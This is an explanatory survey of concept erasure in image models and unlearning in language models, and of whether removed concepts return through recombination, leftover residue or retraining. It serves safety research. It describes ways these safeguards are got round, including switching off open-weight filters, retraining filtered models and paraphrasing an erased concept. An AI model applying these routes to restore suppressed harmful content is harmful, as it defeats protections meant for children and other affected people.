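# Can erased or suppressed concepts be reassembled from innocuous parts?

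## What does it mean to erase a concept, and what counts as putting it back together?

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are techniques for removing something from a generative AI model after the model has learned it. The target concept is whatever a developer wants the model to be unable to produce or state, such as an artist's style, a person's private data, explicit imagery or knowledge that helps people do harm. Concept erasure is the term for image models. *VisualErase* (2026) describes it as removing a designated concept from a trained model while preserving what the model can otherwise generate. Machine unlearning is the usual term for language models, and it means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or facts. Both deliberately leave most of the model in place. What remains often includes close relatives of the target, its component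 parts, or facts that imply it, which raises the question of whether the target can be recovered from them.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example with three animals. Suppose a model's knowledge of animals consists of six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Now suppose a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. All six features remain, including the five that define a tiger, because the model needs three of them for "cat" and the other three for "zebra". Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's handling of zebras.

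Real models do not contain tidy definitions like these, so we need experiments to find out whether they assemble a removed concept from the parts that were kept. Understanding those experiments requires knowing roughly how the models work and where developers intervene.

### How the models work

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much of the erasure research, has three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise in a compressed representation of an image and predicts which part of it is noise. The program subtracts some of that prediction and repeats the step, often about fifty times. A decoder then expands the result into a visible picture. Developers train the denoising network by adding noise to captioned images and having it predict the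 noise they added.

The prompt gets its grip on the picture through a device called guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions for the half-finished image x at step t: one with the prompt c, written ε(x, c, t), and one without any prompt, written ε(x, t). The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image. The program exaggerates that pull by a factor α greater than 1:

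guided prediction = ε(x, t) + α · [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. For the model, knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 means assigning a high probability to "1948" after a suitable opening. That probability results from a very large number of parameters, or weights, acting together, and the model uses the same weights for countless other sentences. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a record and delete it. Nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights.

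### Where removal happens

Developers can act on the data before training, on the trained model, or on what goes into and comes out of it.

Data filtering means leaving material out of the training set. The makers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, an effort that took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared this version with version 1.4 on 4,703 test prompts. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images from version 1.4 and in 417 of those from version 2.0. We can't tell from the count alone whether the filter missed some explicit images or the model put something together from permitted ones.

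It is also hard to decide what to filter. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer who deletes every copyrighted image of the character may still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Going further and deleting comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would probably remove the character, but it would also remove a great deal that the developer wanted to keep.

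Filters at the other end of the process block certain prompts or outputs. This is suppression, because it makes a concept harder to elicit but leaves the model able to produce it. The first public Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, which users could switch off because the code and weights were public. The same is true of any open-weight model, meaning one whose published parameters anyone can run or retrain. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the concept even if the generating model does not.

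Most research on erasure is about editing the trained model, which takes less compute than retraining and is harder to switch off than a filter.

### An erasure objective in full

Gandikota and colleagues published one of the early editing methods, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, in March 2023. It needs no images of the target, only its name. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy. Write ε_old for the frozen network's predictions and ε_new for those of the network in training. For the target c, training pulls the new prediction towards this value:

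ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η · [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

The bracket is the direction that guidance exaggerates, but with a minus sign, so the edited network moves the picture away from Van Gogh where the original would move it towards him. η sets the strength. With η = 1, the new prediction is the old one reflected about the prediction that the network makes without a prompt. A later version of the paper explains the idea in terms of probability. Under the target prompt, the edited model should draw from the original model's general range of images, but with the probability of each image divided by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is the chance that the image would count as an instance of the target. With η = 1, if one image is twice as likely as another to count as a Van Gogh, its probability relative to the other is halved. Training takes 1,000 small updates.

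The effect of erasure depends heavily on which weights the developer allows to change. The text of the prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained only those layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. When they retrained the remaining layers instead, his style disappeared more generally, but aspects of it also disappeared from the work of many other artists, because styles share features, as the tiger and the zebra do.

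The ESD paper concluded that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, but Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, brought ESD-erased concepts back in several ways.

Other methods share a plan but differ in detail. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) writes the training loss as two terms. The first makes the edited model respond to the target as the old model responded to some substitute, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The second keeps the response to a neutral concept the same. Newer methods vary where the edit is made and how much it covers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the first block of the text encoder, and the edited encoder also works with the newer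 image model Flux. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) trains against a range of expressions for the target instead of a single keyword. Such changes aim to address a criticism that *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) makes of several families of methods, that the erasure stays tied to the prompts used to create it.

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set three criteria for erasing a concept: its name should no longer produce it (efficacy), its synonyms should not produce it either (generality), and unrelated concepts should come out as before (specificity). These criteria are clear for synonyms and unrelated concepts, but much less clear for concepts in between. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and leave the question open. The answer matters because a model might rebuild an erased concept from its relatives and components, and developers have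 no agreed rule for how many of those to remove.

### Unlearning in language models

The plainest unlearning method for language models runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training set. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the text in a forget set, the data that the developer wants the model to lose. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, the developer minimises

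L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the input x. The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. Each halving of the probability lowers the loss by the same amount, however small the probability already is, so training can go on pushing until it wrecks the model. Developers therefore add a retain set, data that the method should preserve, and minimise a sum:

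L = L_GA + λ · L_retain

The second term is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the edited model's predictions on that set differ from the original's. The number λ sets the balance between forgetting and utility, which is how well the model keeps the abilities it was not meant to lose. Facts are connected, so unlearning one can affect others. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored facts about Harry Potter and about US senators by how entangled each was with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, the models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the correlations became slightly negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, in both domains and at every model size.

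The usual ideal for all such methods is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as matching that model's behaviour as closely as possible. But if the retrained model could infer the missing fact from the facts it still had, an unlearned model that behaved identically could too. The unlearning would then meet the definition but fail a developer who wanted the fact to be unavailable.

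### Recomposition, residue and resupply

When researchers report that an erased concept "came back", they may be describing any of three events, and studies often mix them.

Recomposition happens when a model brings back a removed concept by combining concepts or facts it kept. For example, after "tiger" is erased, a model might combine "big", "striped" and "cat" to produce a tiger. An image model might do this with a combination that wasn't in its training data, while a language model might deduce the concept from facts it retains.

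Residue is whatever a model still holds of the target after erasure. If the model draws on residue to produce the target, that is not recomposition, because the information was never removed. Lu and colleagues give an example in *MACE*. They replaced the encoding of the word "puppy" in a prompt with the encoding of the prompt's closing marker, and the model still drew a puppy because the text encoder had already spread information about it over the neighbouring words. An edit that deals only with the word itself will miss that information.

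Resupply means providing the concept again, either in the input or through further training. Shumailov and colleagues call resupply through the input "ununlearning". They note that it works even on a model that was never trained on the concept, since a capable model can reason with a definition in its prompt.

There is no sharp line between recomposition and resupply. If a user asks for a large striped cat and the model produces a tiger, it is reasonable to count that as recomposition because the prompt names only permitted things, even though the user chose how to combine them. A prompt that explains what a tiger is, or includes a photograph of one, supplies the concept itself. Descriptions can fall anywhere between these two cases, so researchers should report exactly what their inputs contained.

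The best way to identify residue is to give the same input to the edited model and to a comparison model trained on the same kept material but never on the target. If the edited model produces the target and the comparison model cannot, the edited model had residue. If both produce it and the target is in the input, this is resupply. If both produce it and the target is not in the input, recomposition is the likely explanation. In that case, removing one of the supposed parts should stop the target from returning.

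Few researchers can afford to train a second large model for this purpose, and its training data may still contain the concept. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues trace this to personal photographs in the training set, taken at places such as Disney World. Someone who assumed that the data contained no images of Mickey would have wrongly concluded that the model had assembled him from other concepts.

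Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found an easier way to distinguish knowledge that survives unlearning from knowledge that retraining supplies. They applied unlearning to facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the held-out years, even indirectly, so if the model recalled them, they must still have been in the weights. When unlearning had done little harm to other abilities, retraining restored at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy for every method they tried on knowledge from the model's original training.

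Many published tests are harder to interpret. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) includes prompts that describe a concept without naming it, for example a deep green, lustrous gemstone in place of "emerald". Suppose a model edited to erase emeralds draws one from this description. The picture would look the same whether the model had combined "green" with "gemstone" or had kept the concept of an emerald intact and lost only its link to the name.

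### Why inspecting the parts one by one is not enough

Deeb and Roger also define removal strictly, using mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A method has removed a fact if, after unlearning, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. The weights would then be no help in guessing whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. They limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from more general knowledge. Recomposition concerns the facts they exclude, which the rest of the model's knowledge can help someone guess.

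Checking the items a model keeps one at a time, and passing each one that reveals nothing about the target, can fail to catch such facts. A standard example from information theory shows why. Two fair coins are tossed independently, and each result is recorded as 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 0 if the results match and 1 if they differ.

| First coin | Second coin | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
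| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only that the first coin shows 0 is left with the top two rows, where the exclusive-or is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same uncertainty remains if the first coin shows 1, or if they see only the second coin. Each coin alone therefore has zero mutual information with the exclusive-or, while the two together provide one bit, which determines it completely. Information that sources provide only jointly is called synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate it from redundancy, the information that several sources each provide. Checking larger groups does not help the inspector either. If there are twenty coins and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, any nineteen of them reveal nothing about the answer.

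So inspecting parts one at a time cannot, in general, establish that the concept is absent from the whole. This limit holds in principle, but how often models behave this way is a separate question. With most concepts, unlike with the coins, a single part already reveals something. "Striped" narrows the animals to tigers and zebras, and an inspector would notice that. A model also may not use the information it has. It would have to combine the parts, just as the two coins must be combined to get the answer, and how readily trained models do that with pictures and facts is an empirical question.

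## Can an image model depict a combination it was never shown?

The simplest way to stop an image model from drawing A with B is to delete every picture of A with B before training. However, the model may still learn to draw them together from the remaining pictures of A alone and B alone. This ability to produce combinations absent from the training data is called compositional generalisation, and a filter that removes only the combination won't stop a model that has it.

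Developers want image models to depict combinations they were never shown, since no collection of photographs shows every animal in every colour. Large models can do this for some combinations but not others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in a range of colours, but when asked for a coloured panda it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Such examples are weak evidence that a model can produce new combinations, because the training data may have included lizards in those colours. Researchers therefore train small models on data they control completely.

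### Learning the parts, then the whole

Okawa and colleagues used eight kinds of picture, each showing a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The training set contained only four kinds: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The model received three binary digits instead of a caption, so a weak text encoder could not cause any failure. The researchers then asked the model for the four missing kinds. Three of these differed from something in the training set by one property. The fourth, the small blue triangle, differed from everything in it by at least two.

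Classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each result, and the score was the product of the three probabilities. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model had learned rough shapes and sizes, but it strongly favoured red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to colour the one-step combinations blue when asked for blue. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass.

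Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model of learning. Suppose a combination needs n separate skills, and at each step of training the model has a probability p of acquiring any skill it still lacks. It never loses a skill. After t steps it has any one skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and it has all of them with probability

P(n) = [1 − (1 − p)^t]^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of having one skill is 40% after 10 steps, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. The chance of having all three skills in a combination is 6%, 26% and 87% at the same points, so the combination lags behind its parts and then catches up quickly. Larger combinations don't take much longer, because the number of steps needed to reach a given probability grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. With the same p, reaching 90% takes 45 steps for one skill, 66 for three and 89 for ten.

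Part of the suddenness comes from multiplying the scores for the three skills. The product stays low until the weakest skill improves, whereas the average of the scores rises smoothly. But the product is the right measure for someone judging a filter, who needs to know whether the whole forbidden combination appears.

The same experiments suggested two limits on this ability. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles, the only blue objects in the training set, and found that about ten were enough for the model to learn to change colour. It needed a larger number of triangles to learn to change shape. They concluded that an imperfect filter might be enough if it left fewer examples than the model needed. In another run, the only small object in the training set was a blue triangle. Because the model had never seen "small" apart from "triangle", it drew small triangles when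 asked for small circles, and further training on some of the missing kinds of object did not correct this.

### Which combinations succeed

That failure suggests that variety matters more than quantity. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models from scratch on simple synthetic pictures and withheld chosen combinations. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 pairings. They kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many pairings the images covered. Accuracy on the withheld pairings rose with coverage, and at 75% coverage the models trained on 10,000 images got both colour and shape right on every one. Using more images of the same pairings did not consistently help.

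In a further test they varied the number of shapes and colours, and calculated the average number of colours the model had seen each shape in. With two colours per shape, accuracy on withheld pairings was near 40%. With four it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%.

These results suggest that filtering out a single combination may not prevent a model from depicting it. Deleting one of 32 pairings leaves 31, which is more variety than the models needed for a perfect score.

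Some combinations were much harder. When Sethi and colleagues asked for an unseen pairing of a shape and a number of objects, the model drew the right shape only 10% of the time even at 75% coverage, mostly because it drew objects that touched and merged. Models also did poorly on values outside the range they had seen. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, every model failed at radii of 27 pixels and above. The evidence that models can produce new parts is much weaker than the evidence that they can recombine familiar ones.

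Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*. They argue that earlier successes, including Okawa's, came from pictures of single objects whose properties varied continuously, so the training data densely covered the possible combinations. Their own scenes contain several objects. For each task they made a ten-by-ten grid of combinations, such as ten colours of sphere with ten colours of cube, and withheld between 10 and 80 of the 100 from training. Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as they withheld more. Larger datasets helped but did not remove the decline.

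Performance declined least for colours, more for counts, and most for spatial relations. A model that got a colour wrong usually chose a similar one, and a model that miscounted was usually off by one, but mistakes about position showed no clear pattern. In more realistic scenes, when asked to draw two kinds of object that never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one of them. So filtering out all pictures of two particular objects together might work better than filtering out all pictures of an object in a particular colour. Even then, if a developer withholds only one combination and keeps the rest, the model faces one of the easier versions of the task.

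### Blondes with eyeglasses

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extended the test from geometric shapes to photographs of people. They trained models on images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as hair colour. Each training set contained 4,000 images of blondes without eyeglasses and between 64 and 4,000 images of people with eyeglasses and some other hair colour. The models had 295 million parameters and worked with images of 128 by 128 pixels. They produced images of blondes with eyeglasses, although none of the training sets included any.

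How often they did so depended on the number of eyeglasses images. About 0.1% of the outputs showed a blonde with eyeglasses when there were 750 of these images, and 1.5% did when there were 1,000. Kale and colleagues call this rate a measure of propensity, meaning how often the combination appears when nobody makes a special effort to get it.

A second version used black hair in place of blonde and measured capability instead, which is how often the model can produce the combination when Kale and colleagues steer it there. The share of outputs showing a black-haired person with eyeglasses was 9% with 64 eyeglasses images and 27% with 250.

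A developer testing a filter by sampling the blonde model with 750 eyeglasses images would see the combination about once in a thousand pictures and might decide that the filter had worked. The black-hair model had a third as many eyeglasses images but produced the combination in more than a quarter of its outputs. Some of that difference may come from the hair colour, which the researchers changed along with the sampling method, but a low rate in casual use doesn't establish that a model lacks the capability.

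The black-hair results also cast doubt on the idea that a filter only has to bring the number of images below a threshold. Kale and colleagues read their findings as agreeing with Okawa's, and the jump between 750 and 1,000 images does look like a threshold. But there is no such jump in the capability figures, which rise by a factor of three when the number of images rises by a factor of four. The smallest number tried was 64, so the experiment did not find a level at which the combination stopped appearing.

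This is one of the cleaner demonstrations of recomposition in photographs. The researchers trained the models from scratch, which rules out knowledge left over from earlier training, and nobody supplied a picture of the combination. The main doubt is that some blondes labelled in CelebA as having no eyeglasses may have been wearing them, in which case the models would have seen a few examples of the combination.

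### Why child-safety groups want the parts kept apart

Kale and colleagues' subject is child sexual abuse material, which researchers may not lawfully possess, train on or generate. In the United States, even deliberately generating it for a safety test would break the law. They therefore used eyeglasses as a stand-in.

As a first step, developers can find known illegal images by matching training data against databases, and remove them. But the legal definition combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a training set with no illegal images may still contain many ordinary pictures of children and a lot of legal adult content. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written by Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, with the group All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, recommends keeping depictions of children and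 adult sexual content apart in training data, so that no single model learns both. Stability AI committed to doing this for its image, video and audio models in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the other companies that pledged to follow the report's recommendations.

The commitment can only bind companies that train models. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, the hosting platform Civitai said that it doesn't develop models, so it has no training data to clean.

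In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether concept filtering prevents models from generating such material. They filtered out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". As a harmless proxy, they tried to prevent the depiction of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the adult content.

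The first difficulty was finding the images to remove. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods, which examined the picture, the caption or both. In a sample of one dataset, the best method detected 93.9% of the images of children but also flagged 35% of the images without children. They estimate that this method would miss at least 9,800 images of children in the full dataset of 2.3 million images, and about 519,000 in a second dataset of 34 million images with human faces. Developers use billions of images for commercial models, and at that scale the method would miss millions.

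The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, with everything else the same. Human raters scored their confidence that each output showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering lowered that confidence by more than two points on a seven-point scale. In the images that still counted as successes, the people looked at least six years older on average. But the filtered models could still produce the proxy, and in few enough attempts that Creţu and colleagues call the protection limited.

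This is good evidence that the filter fails in practice but poor evidence of recomposition, because the filtered models had still been trained on images of thousands of children, some of whom may have been wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues also followed the usual industry practice of training only the denoising network and using a pretrained text encoder, which retained whatever it had already learned about children. The older appearance of the people suggests that the models relied on images the filter had left in the training data, though the study does not separate the effect of children the filter missed from that of teenagers and young adults it allowed.

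Further training weakened even this protection. After the filtered models were trained on images of children again, they produced the proxy almost as readily as the unfiltered ones. Open-weight models are especially exposed to this kind of resupply.

To test whether a perfect filter would hold up better, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept the model could not have seen. They used Sprigatito, a Pokémon introduced after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw it from its name or from any of 20 written descriptions. A model therefore cannot always assemble a concept from its parts. A verbal description of a cartoon character leaves out many details, and the model filled them in wrongly. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts, and in 85 when the researchers scrambled the name to remove the Spanish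 word for "kitten". The model learned the character from the new training and combined it with glasses, which it already knew.

The filter also affected concepts it wasn't meant to remove. A general measure of image quality barely changed, so the researchers tested "playground", "mother" and "woman" individually. Playgrounds became harder to generate for the model trained on the face dataset, probably because almost every playground picture in that dataset included a child. Mothers became easier to generate but looked older. Women and mothers appeared more often in paintings or other stylised images. A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others.

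### Removing more, or removing differently

A developer can respond by removing a broader concept. Creţu and colleagues point to GLIDE, an early text-to-image model whose developers trained a version without pictures of people. They could not get it to produce any image of a person, harmful or not. Because its training data contained no people, the model lacked a component that every unwanted image of a person would need. It was also far less general than any model that companies now offer, since most users want to draw people at least sometimes.

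For broader categories of harm, it is unclear which component a developer would have to remove. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on nearly 8 million images, after deleting every image that a safety classifier had flagged for violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm or one of several other categories. They tested it with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which aimed to produce unsafe images. The classifier flagged 16.6% of the generated images. Deleting every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged reduced the figure only to 13.6%.

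Friedrich and colleagues think that the model composes unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. They reach this explanation by ruling out others. A majority of the three remaining classifiers flagged only 1% of the images that had passed the first filter, so the unsafe images it missed seem too few to account for the result. False alarms don't explain it either, since the classifier flagged only about 1% of the images from ordinary prompts. But the text encoder accounts for some of the effect, since replacing it with one that another team had trained to unlearn unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Some of what looked like composition may therefore have come from unsafe meanings already in the text encoder, which the developers had not trained themselves.

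The rates of nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed the share of unsafe images in the training data, while the rates of hate and self-harm did not. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can depict humiliation by arranging ordinary people in a certain way. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may be responsible for categories like hate and self-harm. The same pattern would appear if the model composed such images from ordinary material.

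Filtering the training data still lowered the rate of unsafe outputs, from 20.6% to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of quality. In the unfiltered dataset, 1.2% of the images were unsafe. Further training of the filtered model on a small set of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had passed as safe, then raised the rate to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the model had simply become better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

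Another approach keeps the restricted images in the training data and tries to control where the model stores what it learns from them. A photograph of a rifle on a beach also contains sand, shadows and dark metal, and a developer who deletes the photograph loses those too. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh et al., 2026) rebuilds the attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture. In one version, each layer has a safe branch, a restricted branch and a shared branch, all with separate weights. A language model splits every caption. For the rifle photograph, it sends "an assault rifle" to the restricted branch and a description of a dark object resting on sand to the shared branch. After training, the developer detaches the restricted branch and uses the rest.

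In a small demonstration, Rajan and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits. The permitted digits, 0 to 4, appeared only in thin strokes, while the restricted digits, 5 to 9, appeared in both thin and thick strokes. After they detached the restricted branch, the model drew thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, and did not draw 5 to 9. It had learned thickness from the restricted digits and applied it to the permitted ones. The design relies on compositional generalisation and is meant to limit it to combinations the developer wants.

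Rajan and colleagues also trained models on CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. They restricted 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters, children and five harmless concepts, which together covered about 38% of the images. They compared three models:

| Training | Restricted concept appeared when requested | Prompt-following score on permitted concepts (DPG-Bench) |
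|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.42% | 84.21 |
| Permitted images only | 5.87% | 79.30 |
| All images, restricted branch detached | 13.29% | 82.31 |

The detachable branch recovered more than half of the quality lost through filtering, but the restricted concepts appeared more than twice as often as with filtering alone. Some of that is probably knowledge that leaked into the shared branch during training. Some may be recomposition, which the design allows because Rajan and colleagues count Batman as removed when the model no longer produces the recognisable whole, and deliberately leave the mask, cape and suit available as separate features. In an earlier test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they described restricted objects without naming them, for example a small red beetle with black spots in place of a ladybird. Most of the protection held against these descriptions,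 with one version of the Pristine model producing the object 6.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the same architecture trained on everything.

The method works only for concepts the developer listed before training. Part of its protection may come from using a language model to split users' prompts, a step that anyone running an open-weight copy could skip.

### What small models can show about large ones

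If a model trained on 4,000 blondes without eyeglasses and some other people with eyeglasses can draw a blonde with eyeglasses, then deleting every example of a combination does not guarantee that a model cannot produce it. One clear success is enough to show this, whatever the size of the model.

The numbers are much less likely to apply to other models. Ten blue circles were enough in one experiment, while 64 pairs of eyeglasses gave a 9% success rate in another. There is little reason to expect either figure to hold for a commercial model trained on billions of images. Okawa and colleagues compare their synthetic models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which help researchers form hypotheses about the human brain but don't directly yield treatments. Kale and colleagues leave open how their threshold would change in larger models.

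There is some evidence on how scale affects recomposition, but it is mixed. Creţu and colleagues found the proxy easier to generate after training on the larger of their two datasets and expect the trend to continue, but that dataset also consisted entirely of pictures with faces, which would help with a task about faces. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their model, the share of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 16.6% to 16.3%. If Jeong and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues are right that variety matters most, web-scale data should favour recomposition, because it shows most things in many settings. It would also contain more images that the filter had missed. A large filtered model that produced the forbidden combination would probably be drawing on both recomposition and missed images, and an outside tester could not distinguish the two.

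The choice of proxy also matters. Glasses cover a small, predictable part of a face, so adding them is more like the colour changes that Jeong's models handled best than the spatial relations they handled worst. A model that can add glasses to a child may therefore still fail at a combination that involves the whole scene, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only images with faces. It would be more dangerous if a model failed on the proxy but succeeded on the real target, which might happen and which researchers have no lawful way to check. Of the groups that Kale and colleagues consider, only law enforcement agencies are allowed to generate the target material to assess a model, and they may lack the money or technical expertise to do so. Kale and colleagues want governments to create secure, narrowly limited ways for vetted institutions to run these tests.

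## Does an erased concept return through its kinds, attributes and neighbours?

A model trained on filtered data has seen few or no examples of the target, whereas an edited model had already learned it before the edit. The edit usually uses the target's name to steer the model away from it. But users can also ask for a particular kind of the target, add an adjective or describe it, and the model learned many of those words from other captions. Widening the edit to cover such prompts could also impair the model's handling of neighbouring concepts.

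### Kinds and adjectives

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a systematic test of both problems, the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE). It arranges 79 everyday objects in a tree under 11 broad categories such as vehicle and food. Below each object are its variants, which add any combination of size (small, medium or large), colour (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, so every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts and the benchmark has 5,056. Each model generated four images per prompt.

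The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion. Two of them, ESD and MACE, were discussed earlier. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, RECE finds inputs that still recover the target and suppresses them, SPM trains a small add-on, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to defeat the erasure. The researchers then checked what each image contained using CLIP, an image classifier, and three models that answer questions about pictures. The results from all four were broadly similar, and the figures below are from CLIP.

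When the target is an object, its variants should disappear with it. Target accuracy, the share of images across all prompts in which the checker finds the target, was 93% before erasure and between 23% and 34% afterwards, depending on the method. All the methods could stop "a bird" from producing a bird, but the edited models still produced one for "a red bird". Failures became more common as prompts moved further from the object's name alone.

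Results for individual objects varied widely around the averages. After MACE erased teddy bears, they still appeared in 77% of the images, while forks appeared in only 16% after it erased them. Forks were an easy case, though, because the unedited model drew one only 37% of the time.

Saha and colleagues also erased whole categories. After erasing "vehicle", for example, they asked for cars, buses and bicycles, with and without adjectives, and counted how often the checker found a vehicle:

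| Erased category | Category found before erasure | Category found after erasure (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

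For seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method tested. Some of these labels are odd targets because, for example, a fork isn't a kind of kitchen, and it is debatable whether erasing "kitchen" should remove forks. Vehicle, animal, food and furniture are clearer cases, and erasing them lowered the rate by less than eight percentage points.

A likely reason is that the model doesn't use the benchmark's tree. A model that learned to draw cars from pictures captioned "car" doesn't need the word "vehicle" to draw one, so it can still draw cars from the word "car" after an edit tied to "vehicle".

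Developers can respond by listing a concept's kinds and erasing those. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups subtypes such as jay, macaw and bald eagle under "bird" and erases each group jointly, which is more efficient than erasing them separately. This approach still requires someone to think of every kind.

Saha and colleagues tried a similar remedy for adjectives by erasing all 63 variants of an object along with its plain name. When they erased everything at once, the edited models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. In the published examples, no model then drew a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE continued to produce objects resembling couches.

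### Adjectives that outlive their object

SEE measures attribute leakage with prompts that name two objects and attach an adjective to the erased one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. It counts how often the adjective appears on the other object, such as when the model draws a blue potted plant. The unedited model already made this mistake in 35% of images. After erasure the rate was between 52% and 61%, so the published leakage figures of 17 to 26% are percentage-point increases over the unedited model. In one example, a model with "bench" erased drew a wooden bird when asked for a wooden bench and a bird.

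Size words leaked most, which calls for some caution, since a classifier can't easily judge whether a doughnut is "large".

Leakage shows that the model can still use an attribute after losing the object it described, and recomposition would need such surviving parts. But leakage does not mean that the target has returned, because a picture of a blue plant contains no couch.

### Damage to neighbours

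Developers could try to remove more of those parts, but the target's neighbours need them too. Bui and colleagues measured how far the damage from an erasure spreads. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, one of which was dog breeds, and generated 500 images of each. They scored a model's ability to draw concept j as G(j), the share of those images for which a classifier included j in its top five guesses. The effect on j of erasing concept e is the drop in that score:

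Δ(e, j) = G_before(j) − G_after(j)

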